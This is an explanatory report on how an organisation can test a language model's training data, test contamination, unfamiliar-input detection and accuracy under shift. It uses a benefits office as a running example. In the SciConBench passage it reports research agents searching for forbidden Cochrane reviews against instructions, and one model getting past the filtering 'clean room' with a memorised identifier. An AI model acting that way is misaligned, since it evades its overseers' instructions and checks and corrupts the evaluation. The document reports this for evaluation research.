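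Evidence accumulates over many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when investigators test multiple documents together. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection four times in five. The office could in principle test whether a whole benefits manual was in the training data, but it would need similar documents that were certainly not in the data and a reference model close to the one being tested.

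Banaei and colleagues also found that the scientific papers they left out of the training data became more probable under the model, presumably because it had trained on similar papers. This gain was nearly twice the additional gain from inserting a paper itself. A model can therefore become familiar with a subject without training on any particular document about it, which makes copying harder to prove but is encouraging for the office.

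### Extracting memorised text

A model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct the text from the model's weights. To test for this, researchers give the model the opening of a passage and see whether it continues with the original words. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on passages throughout 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens, calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

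Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given its first few words. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that popular books are easier to extract, probably because the training data contains more copies of them.

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to reproduce it doesn't rule that out, because models do not memorise everything they train on. The office could test a model this way with official guidance, by giving it the start of a paragraph to complete. A model that fills in last year's savings limit has learned an outdated version of the guidance.

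### Knowledge cutoffs and public summaries

Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. *Dated Data* (2024) shows that the effective cutoff can be much earlier and can differ between sources of text. A web crawl made in one year contains many older versions of pages, and programs that remove duplicates can leave near-identical old copies in place. In the paper's example, someone asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

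*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from how well models answer time-sensitive questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff of July 2024. The model itself gave its cutoff as September 2021. It declined only 32% of questions about events after the measured cutoff.

The office can run a small version of this test on its own rules. Staff could list every limit that has changed in the past five years, ask the model for each one with its search tools switched off, and note the most recent change it gets right.

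Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template of July 2025 asks them to name the main public datasets, describe data from other sources such as licences and users, and list the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% of those they crawled. The office might learn from such a summary that the developer had crawled the government's website, but not which pages or which year's versions.

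### Contaminated tests

Training data can also include the test questions. Suppose the office copies 300 of its 1,000 test questions from a public quiz, and the model has memorised all 300 answers. If it gets 80% of the other 700 questions right, its score is (300 + 560)/1,000 = 86%, six points higher than it would get on new questions.

To detect contamination, Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces and searched for them in large collections of text. They classed a question as "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces turned up. In DCLM-baseline, a collection made for training language models, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, were dirty. For SQuAD, a reading test, they checked the passages instead of the questions, and 40.1% were dirty. In 82.6% of all dirty cases, the collection contained the question and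 the correct answer exactly as in the benchmark. New benchmarks become contaminated over time. None of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition were in the older collections, but three were in a web crawl from early 2025.

These figures describe collections of text, and a developer may have filtered out the test questions before training. The search also misses reworded questions, and Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that these too can affect scores if they are in the training data. The office's best protection is to write new questions and keep them off the internet.

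### When the model can search the web

A model with a search tool can find a test's answers while taking the test, even if they were never in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this in research agents, models that search repeatedly before answering. They checked the search results for suspicious web addresses and the pages the agent opened for the wording of the question, and they used another model to identify the answer itself.

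On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the study's main agent found answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% right when it had found the answer and 84.4% when its search had turned up only web addresses associated with the benchmark. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. Their comparison assumes that questions with leaked answers are no easier than the others, which may not be true.

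*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, which are respected summaries of medical evidence. Each question comes from a review's stated objectives, and the review's conclusions serve as the answer. Language models break an AI agent's answer and the published conclusions into single facts and compare them. The resulting F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the review supports the agent's facts and the agent covers the main facts in the published conclusions.

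Jung reports finding in the agents' logs that they were searching for the Cochrane reviews, despite instructions not to. The team therefore built a "clean room", software that filters the reviews and pages derived from them out of the search results. One model got round an early version by using a memorised identifier to request a review from a scientific database. The main comparison used 268 reviews published after every model's training cutoff, so that no model could have memorised their conclusions.

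| System | F1 without web access | F1 with the open web | F1 in the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system scored between 0.020 and 0.172 lower in the clean room than on the open web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly all of its gain from web access. Newer models do better, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room.

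Whether looking up the answer is a fault depends on what the agent is for. Jung and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could weigh up medical studies themselves, and they couldn't learn that from an agent that copied the published conclusion. But a patient asking about a treatment would want the agent to find the Cochrane review, and the benefits office wants its model to look up the current rules. For a model with search, coverage has to include the documents it can retrieve when someone asks a question, so it can include a rule that changed yesterday.

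An AI tool can have access to the right document and still give a wrong answer. Jung and colleagues also tested consumer tools that could reach the published reviews. They found at least one statement that contradicted the review in 50.8% of the answers from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, and in 56.3% of those from Google AI Overview. They also examined 20 logs of agents at work. In 18 of them, the agents made errors in combining the evidence, such as overstating how certain it was, and in six they made errors in finding or choosing sources.

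Even if office staff know nothing about the model's training data, they can check whether the documents available to it include the current rules. They still have to test whether it retrieves the right rule and applies it correctly. Questions about the April change in the savings limit are especially useful for this, because the training data may include years of web pages with the old limit, while the document the model should retrieve has the new one.

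## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The office's tests cover only the kinds of question that staff thought to include. Once the model is in use, some claimants will ask about other things, and the office would like a program to flag those questions as they arrive. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection.

A program scores each input by how unfamiliar it is. The developer chooses a threshold, and the program flags every input whose score lies beyond it. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, because they have plenty of familiar inputs and few unfamiliar ones.

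The office first has to decide what counts as familiar. It cannot see its model's training data, which probably includes text on nearly every subject anyway, but it can compare new questions with those it has already tested. A flagged question is unlike the tested ones, so the accuracy measured on them may not apply to it.

### Four scores

Most of the standard scores come from research on classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose the office has a small classifier that sorts questions into three topics: who qualifies, savings and reporting. For each question, the network computes a list of internal numbers, called features, and uses them to compute one number per topic, called a logit. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

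| Score | Formula | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | max over k of exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j) | Low value |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(f_k) | High value |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | High value |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖z − z_(k)‖ | High value |

Here f_k is the logit for class k, and z is the input's list of features. μ_c is the average of these lists over the training examples in class c, and S, the covariance matrix, measures how much the features vary and how they vary together. z_(k) is the list of features for the k-th closest training example.

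Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 using a classifier's highest class probability to detect unfamiliar inputs. If a question about savings gets logits of 4, 1 and 0, its highest probability is 94%. A question about dog licences might get 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Its highest probability would then be 41%, so a threshold of 60% would flag it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple scores like this one still tend to match the best methods on demanding benchmarks.

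The softmax function uses only the differences between logits, so logits of 0, −3 and −4 also give 94%, although they indicate much less evidence for any topic. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, also depends on how high the logits are. It is −4.07 for the first savings question and −0.07 for these logits.

The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to their normal spread. For a feature that varies independently of the others, a gap of 5 adds 25 to the score if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10. The nearest-neighbour distance, from Sun and colleagues (2022), does not assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average, but the program has to store and search the training examples.

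### When foreign images look more likely than familiar ones

A generative model can estimate an input's probability density, which is roughly how likely the input is under the training distribution. Flagging low-density inputs is perhaps the most direct way to detect unfamiliar ones, but it can fail. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative image models can assign higher density to images of a different kind than to images of the kind they trained on.

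This is possible because the most probable outcome isn't always typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but nobody will ever see it. Likewise, an image can have a high density but look nothing like the training images.

Li and colleagues add a more general reason. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar number, it correctly identifies the unfamiliar one about 85% of the time. A deliberately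 wrong model, which always scores lower numbers as more familiar, is right 92% of the time. In a test on real image features, a density model got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as the researchers made it fit the familiar ones less well.

### How researchers measure a detector

The share of such pairs that a detector ranks correctly is its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve":

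AUROC = P(the unfamiliar input gets the more suspicious score) + ½ · P(tie)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The measure is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. But it can make a detector look better than it is when unfamiliar inputs are rare. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, as particularly informative in that case.

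Researchers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, but they define it in two opposite ways. Some papers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and report the share of familiar ones it also flags. Others set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Lower is better under both definitions, but they measure different errors. For the office, a false alarm wastes staff time, while a missed unfamiliar question may lead to a wrong answer.

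### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 2% of the office's 10,000 monthly questions are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them while also flagging 10% of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200 unfamiliar questions and 980 of the 9,800 familiar ones, so only about 16% of the 1,160 flagged questions are unfamiliar. Spending five minutes on each flagged question would take staff about 97 hours a month, and the detector would still miss 20 unfamiliar ones.

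The office scores a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −3 and a question left to staff as 0. On that scale, this detector could do more harm than good. Suppose the model gets 90% of familiar questions right but only 40% of unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar question it answers is worth 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 points on average, so passing 180 of them to staff gains 252 points. Each familiar question is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so passing on 980 of them loses 588. The detector would raise the total score only if it flagged fewer than about 4.3% of familiar questions.

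The office could measure the 10% false-alarm rate, but it would struggle to establish the 90% detection rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that developers can find a detector's false-alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate, because they have no representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs. Developers can estimate the effect of some simpler checks. In the paper's example, half of the cases in which a car component operates outside its intended scope occur outside Germany, and a check catches 99% of those, so it detects 49.5% of all such cases. The office could similarly search each question for the names of benefits introduced since its last round of tests.

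### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, that no method can detect every kind of unfamiliar input. In their setting, a method learns only from familiar examples. It succeeds if its expected error approaches the lowest that any rule in its class can achieve as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every distribution of unfamiliar inputs under consideration, however common those inputs are.

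One obstacle is overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar inputs. "Does my grant count as savings?" might refer to a grant that the office has tested or to a new one. If new grants are rare, the best rule lets the question through, and if they are common, the best rule flags it. The familiar examples are the same in both situations, so a method that learns only from them cannot choose correctly in both. For any given pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, Fang and colleagues show that success requires the following to hold for every share α of unfamiliar inputs:

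lowest overall error = (1 − α) · lowest error on familiar inputs + α · lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

In other words, a single rule must be able to do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once. This can be impossible when the two kinds overlap, because any rule must treat the grant question the same way whichever kind it belongs to.

Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Their result applies to classes of rules that have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) but can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. An intuitive reason is that any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be either unfamiliar or of a familiar kind missing from the examples.

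Their positive results hold only under restrictions. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly the best both for the familiar inputs and for every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. They expect this condition to hold for images that clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style. By the same reasoning, the office should find it easier to detect a question about passports than one about a rarely claimed benefit whose rules closely resemble those of common benefits.

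The impossibility results also depend on a strict definition of learning. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of them become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that does not require the same guarantee in every case. The paper also notes that detection works reasonably well in practice, despite the pessimistic theory.

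### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that the standard scores are flawed in principle because they don't show whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. Distances between features show only whether the input's features are unusual, and class probabilities show only whether the classifier is unsure of the label.

To demonstrate the problem with using a network's features to detect unfamiliar inputs, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It classified the three trained categories with 95% accuracy, but it had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

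Larger models reduce this problem only slowly. To estimate the best that any feature-based score could do, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult benchmark, where 1 is perfect. Real detectors did worse, largely because they could not identify which features mattered. Choosing the most useful features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets.

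Class probabilities can be misleading about whether an input is unfamiliar. A photograph of several objects can make a classifier unsure of the label even when such photographs were common in training. Class probabilities distinguished these images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 image models, when scores based on logits accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. In a test on text, a model judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence followed from another, but the scores accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

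The usual remedies have drawbacks. Developers can train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar examples, but in one experiment this reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. They can also add an "anything else" class. When Li and colleagues trained such a class on cups and skyscrapers, the classifier assigned bottles and cans to it but not hamsters or mice, which were more like the porcupines it had been trained to recognise.

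More recent results are similar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested classifiers on a new image benchmark. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, every conventionally trained classifier it tested also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. Mahalanobis-type scores did best for six of the eight models, but by small margins.

Even if the office could detect every unfamiliar input, it would not know which answers were wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best, because a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure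 Detection* (2026), methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at predicting failures. The April change in the savings limit is an extreme case, because it would not affect any score based only on the questions.

### The case for detection

Supporters of detection can accept much of this criticism. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) agrees that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. But engineers build a system's safety case around an intended operating domain, so they cannot guarantee its safety outside it. On this view, a flag is useful even when the answer is right, because it shows that the evidence for the system's safety no longer applies.

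Some of the poor results also come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one in which the supposedly unfamiliar inputs included a class from the training data. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still presents its findings as support for those of Li and colleagues, because it also found a gap between ordinary detectors and detectors with access to unfamiliar examples.

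Another response is to combine the two goals. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for a single evaluation that counts both a system's mistakes on familiar inputs and its failures to reject unfamiliar ones. This would suit the office, which cares about wrong answers whatever their cause.

The argument from the safety case is sound, but it helps only if the detector can detect the edge of the operating domain, which Li and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt. The office would do better to use flags to find topics for its next round of tests than to assume that unflagged questions are safe. Staff could then read a sample of the flagged questions, and false alarms would be much less of a problem.

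### Detectors for language models in 2026

A language model computes a list of features for every token. A common method for detecting unfamiliar text averages these lists, then measures the Mahalanobis distance between the average and the training data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide what is unusual, using an example with two tokens and two features. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate them.

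The AP-OOD detector instead learns several weighted averages, each giving more weight to certain kinds of token. It compares each average with the corresponding one for the familiar texts and adds up the squared differences. This might help the office flag a long message about savings that contains a single sentence about an unfamiliar benefit.

Hofmann and colleagues tested a detector called AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. With each method set to accept 95% of familiar articles, AP-OOD let through 4.7% of unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, AP-OOD let through 13%, compared with 74%. Detecting such articles matters because earlier researchers had seen a model of this kind summarise CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". In translation from English to French, AP-OOD still let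 through 70% of unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. The experiments used fairly small models. The researchers expect difficulties with large language models because their training data is secret, they are trained in several stages, and it is hard to find texts that are unfamiliar to them.

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use detection to block harmful prompts. They collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. Three text-embedding models each turn a prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each list, the software computes four measures of how the prompt is placed among its neighbours, such as whether it lies close to any harmless prompt. A statistical model of these 12 measures, fitted to harmless prompts, then scores the prompt.

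The table gives the share of harmless prompts that a system wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. It uses one of the paper's two versions of the detector throughout.

| Benchmark | Type of harmful text | Trust the Typical | Best competing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Hate speech and offensive language | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | Hate speech and offensive language | 3.5% | 10.7% |
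| Civil Comments | Toxic comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | Adversarial prompts | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| BeaverTails | Adversarial prompts | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | Adversarial prompts | 87.6% | 73.8% |

For OffensEval, the paper mainly compares its detector with DuoGuard, which flagged 75.2% of harmless prompts, although the commercial Perspective API did better than DuoGuard. On five of the six adversarial benchmarks, both versions of the detector flagged at least 45% of harmless prompts.

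The good results may also exaggerate how well the detector recognises harm. The harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the reference prompts, while the harmful ones came from other datasets. A detector could therefore succeed partly by recognising a dataset's style. The same flaw made many early membership tests seem to work. On OR-Bench, which tests whether systems wrongly reject harmless prompts that look risky, the detector's best false-alarm rate was 22%, compared with 15% for the safety model LlamaGuard 3.

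The closest match to the office's needs is a gate that checks whether a question is within an assistant's scope. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes one built for Google's Gemma 2 models using only in-scope questions. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The gate learns which features tend to follow which from one layer of the network to the next, and flags questions that produce unusual sequences. In an early version, looking at each layer separately gave an average AUROC of 0.84, and following features from one layer to the next raised it to 0.92.

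The gate did much worse with the smaller Gemma model on a dataset of 150 narrowly defined requests, from banking queries to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson think the autoencoder's features were too coarse to tell such requests apart. The office could have the same trouble if it wanted to admit questions about how savings count but exclude questions about challenging a decision on savings.

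Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, apply the same kind of score to the model's answer, to find out whether the answer is wrong. This comes closer to what Guérin and colleagues asked for. They treat the choice of each token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. One of their scores estimates how far the model's features would have to move before it preferred a different token:

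distance = (logit of the preferred token − logit of the alternative) / ‖w_preferred − w_alternative‖

Here w is the list of weights the model uses to compute a token's logit. The method scales these distances and averages them over the most likely alternatives and over the tokens in the answer. A short average distance suggests that the answer is wrong. The method needs only one answer per question and no access to the training data. It slowed one model down by about 2%.

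On three tests of commonsense and mathematical reasoning, with models of 3 and 7 billion weights, this score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity, a standard measure of how little probability the model assigned to its own text. The new score also beat semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several answers to the same question.

An AUROC of 0.76 means that if the office compares a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer will look more doubtful about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues also report that their method's advantage over others can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as an answer giving the savings limit might be. If the model learned last year's limit from thousands of web pages, it may state the old figure without any sign of doubt that would affect the score.

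## Testing how accuracy changes on unfamiliar tasks

To find out how likely a model is to get an unfamiliar question wrong, researchers test models on familiar cases and on cases that differ from them in a known way, then compare the scores. A flag marking a question as unfamiliar does not show the office how likely an error is.

### Rebuilding two famous tests

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions.

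Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points from the old ImageNet test to the new one, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. If the copies had been exact, each model's scores on the old and new ImageNet tests would have differed by only a point or so, because of chance.

Researchers had tuned their models against the old tests for years, which might have inflated the old scores. In that case the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. In fact they tended to lose the least. On ImageNet, the scores followed this line closely:

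new accuracy ≈ 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder than the old ones. When they kept only the easiest photographs they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

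Small choices in putting a test together can therefore change accuracy by ten points, even when careful researchers follow the same instructions. If two of the office's staff each write 1,000 test questions, the same model may get quite different scores on the two sets. The office can compare two models fairly only by testing both on the same questions.

### A straight line, with exceptions

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern across many kinds of shift, using more than 3,000 trained models. They compared accuracy on familiar images with accuracy on foggy images, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. For most shifts, the models fell close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled both accuracies:

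Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift) + b

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the line a slope a of 0.842 and an intercept b of −0.216. An accuracy of 95% on the old test has a probit of 1.645, which the line converts to 1.169, or 88% accuracy on the new test.

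The line held for neural networks and for much older methods, regardless of how long the researchers trained a model or how much data they used. This relationship is much more precise than the theoretical bounds on error after a shift. Where the line holds, the office can choose the model that does best on familiar questions and expect it to do best on unfamiliar ones too. To predict the model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions, the office would still need some of those questions with known answers, because the line's slope and intercept differ between shifts.

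This pattern has serious exceptions. In one test, models had to identify tumours in breast tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and nobody could have predicted from accuracy at the familiar hospitals which models would do well at the new one. The pattern also did not hold when researchers added random noise to images.

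### The Epic sepsis model

A model in daily use can also do much worse in a new hospital than its developer's tests suggest. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sold a model that estimated patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

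In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. The range in Epic's own documents and related reports was 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model identified 33% of sepsis cases and correctly left 83% of other patients unflagged, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, so only about one in eight flagged patients would have had it.

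Some of the gap came from a disagreement about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they might learn little from a high score.

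Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But the threshold score a hospital needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied from 14 to 37 out of 100. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

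The supplier of a benefits chatbot may report 95% accuracy because it counts an answer as correct when it names the right benefit. A benefits office that buys the chatbot also needs the answer to give the right savings limit. Before comparing its own results with the supplier's, the office should ask which questions the supplier used and how it marked the answers.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

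Marking answers takes staff time, so it would help to estimate accuracy from unmarked questions. Baek and colleagues do this for some shifts by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. When the models' accuracies before and after a shift fall on a line when plotted against each other, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

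To use the method, developers measure how often several pairs of models agree on familiar inputs and on new ones, and fit a line to the results. They then use the line to estimate a model's accuracy on the new inputs from its known accuracy on the familiar ones. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205 on a probit scale. It predicts 89% accuracy on the new test for the model with 95% on the old one, close to the accuracy line's prediction of 88%.

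The table shows how well a straight line fits. An R² of 1 means that all the points lie exactly on it.

| Change in the images | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

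Where both lines fitted well, the estimates were wrong by no more than two percentage points on average. Where the accuracies did not follow a line, the agreement rates did not either, so developers can get some warning that the estimates may be unreliable without having to mark any answers. The slopes seem to match only for neural networks. Simpler kinds of model can produce an agreement line that differs from their accuracy line.

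Comparing models' answers cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share. After the April change in the savings limit, several language models might keep quoting the March figure and agree as often as before, so the estimated accuracy would stay the same while the true accuracy fell. Language models may be especially prone to this because developers train them on much of the same web text. The experiments also mostly involved image classifiers, whose answers are easy to compare, whereas the office would first have to decide when two differently worded paragraphs count as the same answer.

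### Do language models reason or recombine?

Unlike image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, language models can write out solutions step by step. Some researchers think these models learn general methods and can apply them to new problems. Others think the models mostly recombine steps from their training data. If so, a small change to a familiar problem could make a model fail, even if a person who understood the problem would barely notice the change.

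In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on altered versions of 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned each question into a template and generated 50 versions of it with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and others with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

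| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data. This explanation fits the two strongest models in the table less well than the others, because new numbers and extra conditions did little to lower their scores. The best evidence for the explanation is that the irrelevant remarks lowered every model's score.

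### Three objections to the altered problems

One statistical objection is that, with only 100 original questions, a few lucky answers can raise a model's original score by several points. The 50 versions of each question are also alike, so they provide less evidence than 50 unrelated questions would. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova and colleagues, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) criticised the statistical test used by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who defend their own assumptions but accept that, under Ivanova and colleagues', the drop from new names and numbers would not be statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

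Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the experiment with 20 of the original models, using a method that accounts for the similarity between versions. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and when the researchers accounted for this, the effect disappeared in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they found no better explanation than that the models were copying learned patterns. Their study did not cover the irrelevant remarks.

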